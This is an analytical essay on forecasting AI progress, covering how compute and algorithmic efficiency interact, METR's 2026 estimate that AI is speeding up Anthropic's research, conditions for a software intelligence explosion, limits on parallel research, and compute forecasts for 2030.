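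If part of the efficiency gain grows as the cube root of training compute, as in the earlier example of a scale-dependent method, then compute growth of 5 times a year would account for a factor of 1.71 (5^(1/3)) in the threefold yearly efficiency gain. New methods would account for the remaining factor of 1.75, so efficiency would rise only 1.75 times a year if compute stopped growing. Compute would be responsible for 79% of the growth in effective compute when its effect on efficiency is included, compared with 59% when it is left out.

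Algorithmic progress also depends on chips, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. OpenAI spent about nine-tenths of its 2024 research compute on work other than final training runs. A lab that cannot get more chips will therefore find fewer new methods and train smaller models. Capable models in turn speed up the search for better methods by writing code and running experiments.

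How much a shortage of chips would hold back research depends on how well extra researchers can make up for it. Economists often describe this with a formula like the following:

research effort = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and E is the compute available for experiments, both relative to today. The constant ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes √(L × E), and enough labour can produce any amount of research. If ρ is negative, fixed compute limits how much research any amount of labour can produce. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, in which case unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. The table applies the formula with experiment compute held fixed.

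| ρ | 10× the labour | 100× the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2× | 10× | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| −0.5 | 2.3× | 3.3× | 4× |

The three cases differ little after the first tenfold increase in labour but enormously later. A lab's experience so far is therefore weak evidence about where progress would stop. Cunningham and colleagues note that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace compute from changes in the relative prices of the two, but got inconclusive results.

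### Two equations for capability

Cunningham and colleagues use two equations to show how much scale dependence could matter. C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

The first is the simple account. In the second, better methods help only as long as there is enough compute to make use of them. The units in this example are arbitrary:

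| Situation | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| A = 10, T = 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Methods improve 100-fold: A = 1,000, T = 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Compute then grows tenfold: A = 1,000, T = 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Under the second equation, automating research on a fixed stock of chips would produce many excellent methods, but capability would stay at T² until more compute was added.

Cunningham and colleagues present the second equation as an extreme case, but they think Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments conclusively rule out the first. That conclusion is too strong for experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP for the older design. The experiments are still good evidence against the first equation, so the truth probably lies between the two.

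Cunningham and colleagues also raise the best objection to the second equation. Growing compute may have led labs to find methods that work at large scale. With fixed compute, labs would have no reason to seek such methods and no way to test them, so they would try to get more from small runs, as academic researchers already do. The NanoGPT speedrun provides some support for this. Its entrants cut training time 33-fold on fixed hardware in two years, although they took most of the ideas from elsewhere. A lab with fixed compute would probably keep improving its models, but more slowly than labs do now.

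### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

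Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers. If capability improves twice as fast while compute grows at its old rate, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. She estimates that methods are improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research labour must have grown by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, she thinks the figure may now be about 10.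 This is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes, which is worth much more than replacing each researcher with a team of ten.

The same calculation with the growth rates from the start of this section gives similar results:

| Speedup in overall progress | Efficiency gain a year | Efficiency growth compared with before | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 1× | 1× |
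| 1.4× | 9× | 2.0× | 4× |
| 1.9× | 34× | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2.8× | 390× | 5.4× | 30× |

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold uplift from internal models. But such self-reports tend to be too high, and the table is very sensitive to the size of the speedup. The table also depends on the starting rate. If efficiency was already growing 10-fold a year, a 1.9-fold speedup would take only about 6 times the labour.

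The speedup is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that including models from other labs lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. He says adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

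A harder objection is that Anthropic may simply have had the same gain from reinforcement learning that probably made OpenAI's scores rise faster in 2024. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause now are among the parts Anthropic redacted, so outsiders cannot judge them.

According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), the speedup, if the result is right, counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. It does not test milder versions of that view, because under the research formula, speeding up research 3.2-fold takes about 10 times the labour if ρ is 0, 15 times if it is −0.2 and 70 times if it is −0.5. Only the 70-fold increase is far beyond anything Anthropic's staff report. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next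 year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

AI can speed up research without setting off an ever faster cycle. In a software intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating even though the lab gets no more people or chips. Each gain in efficiency has to improve the models' research ability by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next gain. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as a product of three numbers:

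return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

- The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1.
- The research gain is how much total research effort rises when models improve by one ECI point.
- The last number is 6.5, the ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.72. This assumes that better methods raise scores as much as an equivalent increase in compute.

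The research gain must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them 4 times as productive in the spring of 2026, which is a gain of about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, though they expect the gain per point to be rising.

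Different inputs would reverse that conclusion. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research inputs triple, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. Epoch AI has argued that some analyses of an intelligence explosion rely on overly conservative estimates of software progress. However, the fourfold gain applies to labour, so if labour accounts for half of research effort, the 9% falls to about 4%. The newer self-reports could still support a reversal, because a rise from fourfold to 12-fold would meet the 15% threshold for labour alone if the models behind the two figures were no more than seven ECI points apart.

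Tadepalli uses a more detailed model, in which AI must both take over a growing share of research tasks and become cheaper at the tasks it already does, and neither improvement can replace the other. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined, so the roughly even odds largely reflect the lack of good measurements of that rate.

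Even a real explosion could be brief. If a program uses 50% of its chips' peak speed, better code can at most double the program's speed. If training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, cutting one's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which makes such brief spurts likely.

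### How labs measure their progress

Past efficiency gains could make a software-driven intelligence explosion look more likely than it is, because the benefit of new methods depends on scale. Past gains were achieved while compute was growing, and they include the benefit of that growth. During such an explosion, compute would hardly grow, so new methods would never reach the scale at which they work best, and research would return less than past gains suggest.

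Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees with this argument but thinks the effect is small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A study that measures the gain after years of growth in compute would count all 4. Davidson guesses that labs instead compare this year's methods with last year's:

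1. A lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.
2. From the 2025 scaling curve, it calculates that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The measured gain is 3.3.
3. To remove the effect of growing compute, it tests the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. The old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, so the corrected gain is 2.5.

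On a logarithmic scale, the corrected gain is 76% of the measured one, so a return to research of 1 would fall to 0.76. Davidson calls this a small effect, but the estimates are so close to the threshold that reducing them by about a quarter can determine whether they exceed it.

His argument also applies only to measurements made inside the labs, but Cunningham and colleagues take their tripling from the 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues, which covers eleven years of growing compute. By Forethought's estimates, efficiency doubled every 7 months at the frontier but every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the correction could almost halve the return. A one-year comparison also captures only the first step of an explosion. After several rounds of progress on fixed compute, labs might have used up the methods that work well at that scale. Davidson asks companies to publish the downscaled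 comparison, which would replace his guesses with data.

### Dividing research among many agents

The models so far assume that a large enough workforce can make research arbitrarily fast, apart from any limit set by compute. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. A second factory can double output by doing the same thing as the first, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results.

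Some steps also have to happen in order. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 30 are a training run that nobody can shorten. Even if unlimited researchers could finish the other work instantly, the project would still take 30 days, a speedup of about 3.3 times.

In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast people and AI systems find better ways to work in parallel, such as tools that coordinate teams of agents. If these methods improve as fast as the research workforce grows, an explosion proceeds as in the usual models. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automating research raises the rate of progress once, and growth then stays exponential.

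A little evidence suggests that parallel work runs into limits early. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training. Human work costs about $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. But the agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and it measures the value of spending more on one task rather than how well a large team can share it. Trammell proposes testing this by giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time.

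AIs that do research may also be far easier to coordinate than people. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without any training. Trammell accepts that this could produce a large one-time jump in how many of them can work together. He also notes that automation can speed up research by making each AI more intelligent, which takes no extra coordination. His argument adds an unknown to the forecast, and he says researchers have barely studied its value.

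### The forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, forecast that the largest feasible training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. Electricity set that limit. Chip production would allow about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, data about 2 × 10³⁰ and latency about 3 × 10³¹. Latency limits training because the steps must run one after another, and each takes at least as long as signals need to pass through the model and between chips.

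In mid-2025, training compute was on track to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Starting from GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, growth of 4 times a year gives 5 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. Reaching the 2030 figure from that level would require growth of only 3 times a year. If nobody had trained a larger model by the end of 2026, the required rate would rise to 4.5 times a year.

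The hardware for such a run now looks attainable. A 150-day run at 40% of peak 8-bit speed would need about 20 million H100e, 18 times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026. The largest site's capacity would have to double each year to reach that level by the end of 2030, but it has recently grown 3.3 times a year. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.4 times a year, 20 million H100e would draw just under 4 GW, about four times the IT power of today's largest sites.

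Data may be a tighter limit than the 2024 forecast suggested. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, twice the estimated effective stock of public text. Labs can reduce this need by spending more of the compute on reinforcement learning, but that makes latency more important. If a model generates 500,000 tokens per attempt at 100 tokens a second, each attempt takes 83 minutes, so only about 2,600 sequential rounds fit into 150 days. More chips allow more attempts per round, but not more rounds unless the lab overlaps them. The forecast does not account for this shift because it came out just before reasoning models.

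### What a compute slowdown would do to capability

Compute growth may slow well before it reaches a physical limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed to plan and build the next expansion. A trillion-dollar cluster would then arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years, because labs can devote a larger share of their chips to them.

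The effect of a compute slowdown on capability depends mainly on whether algorithmic efficiency slows down too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025) assume that better methods come from research that itself needs growing compute, and conclude that METR's time horizon should grow in proportion to compute growth on a logarithmic scale. Using OpenAI's own compute projections, they estimate that models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a straight-line extrapolation of the trend implies.

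The table compares that assumption with the simple account, in which efficiency keeps tripling every year. The table starts from the recent doubling time of 3.5 months and assumes that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

| Compute growth a year | Doubling time if efficiency is unaffected | Doubling time if efficiency slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
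| 5× | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 3× | 4.3 months | 5.1 months |
| 2× | 5.3 months | 8.1 months |
| None | 8.6 months | no further growth |

Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes a software intelligence explosion by assumption, so it cannot be evidence against one. The historical record cannot confirm the model, because compute and efficiency rose together. Strict proportionality has already failed once, when the doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 after reasoning models arrived, with no matching rise in the growth of training compute. A new kind of training can evidently raise capability faster for a while, but it is unclear whether labs could keep finding such improvements with fewer chips for experiments.

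### When to extend a straight line

A straight-line forecast is reasonable while the causes of the growth are known and can continue. Next year's chip output largely depends on existing factories, so extending recent sales by a year is fairly safe. Longer forecasts depend on companies raising more money and building new factories.

Growth that comes from taking a larger share of something has to slow down, and one can often estimate when. AI chips already used about 97% of high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and AI labs' compute can grow faster than the world's stock only until the labs need every new chip. OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute probably failed this way, once experiments needed more hardware than developers already had.

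Sudden accelerations are harder to predict than slowdowns. Capability scores before September 2024 gave no sign that reasoning models would more than double the rate of improvement, and OpenAI's record of loss was nearly flat before it fell steeply in 2026. Experts considered such changes possible but unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 in which experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

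Missing a break in a trend causes a larger error the further ahead one forecasts. If a forecaster expects the time horizon to double every 7 months and it actually doubles every 3.5, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.8 after six months and by a factor of 35 after three years.
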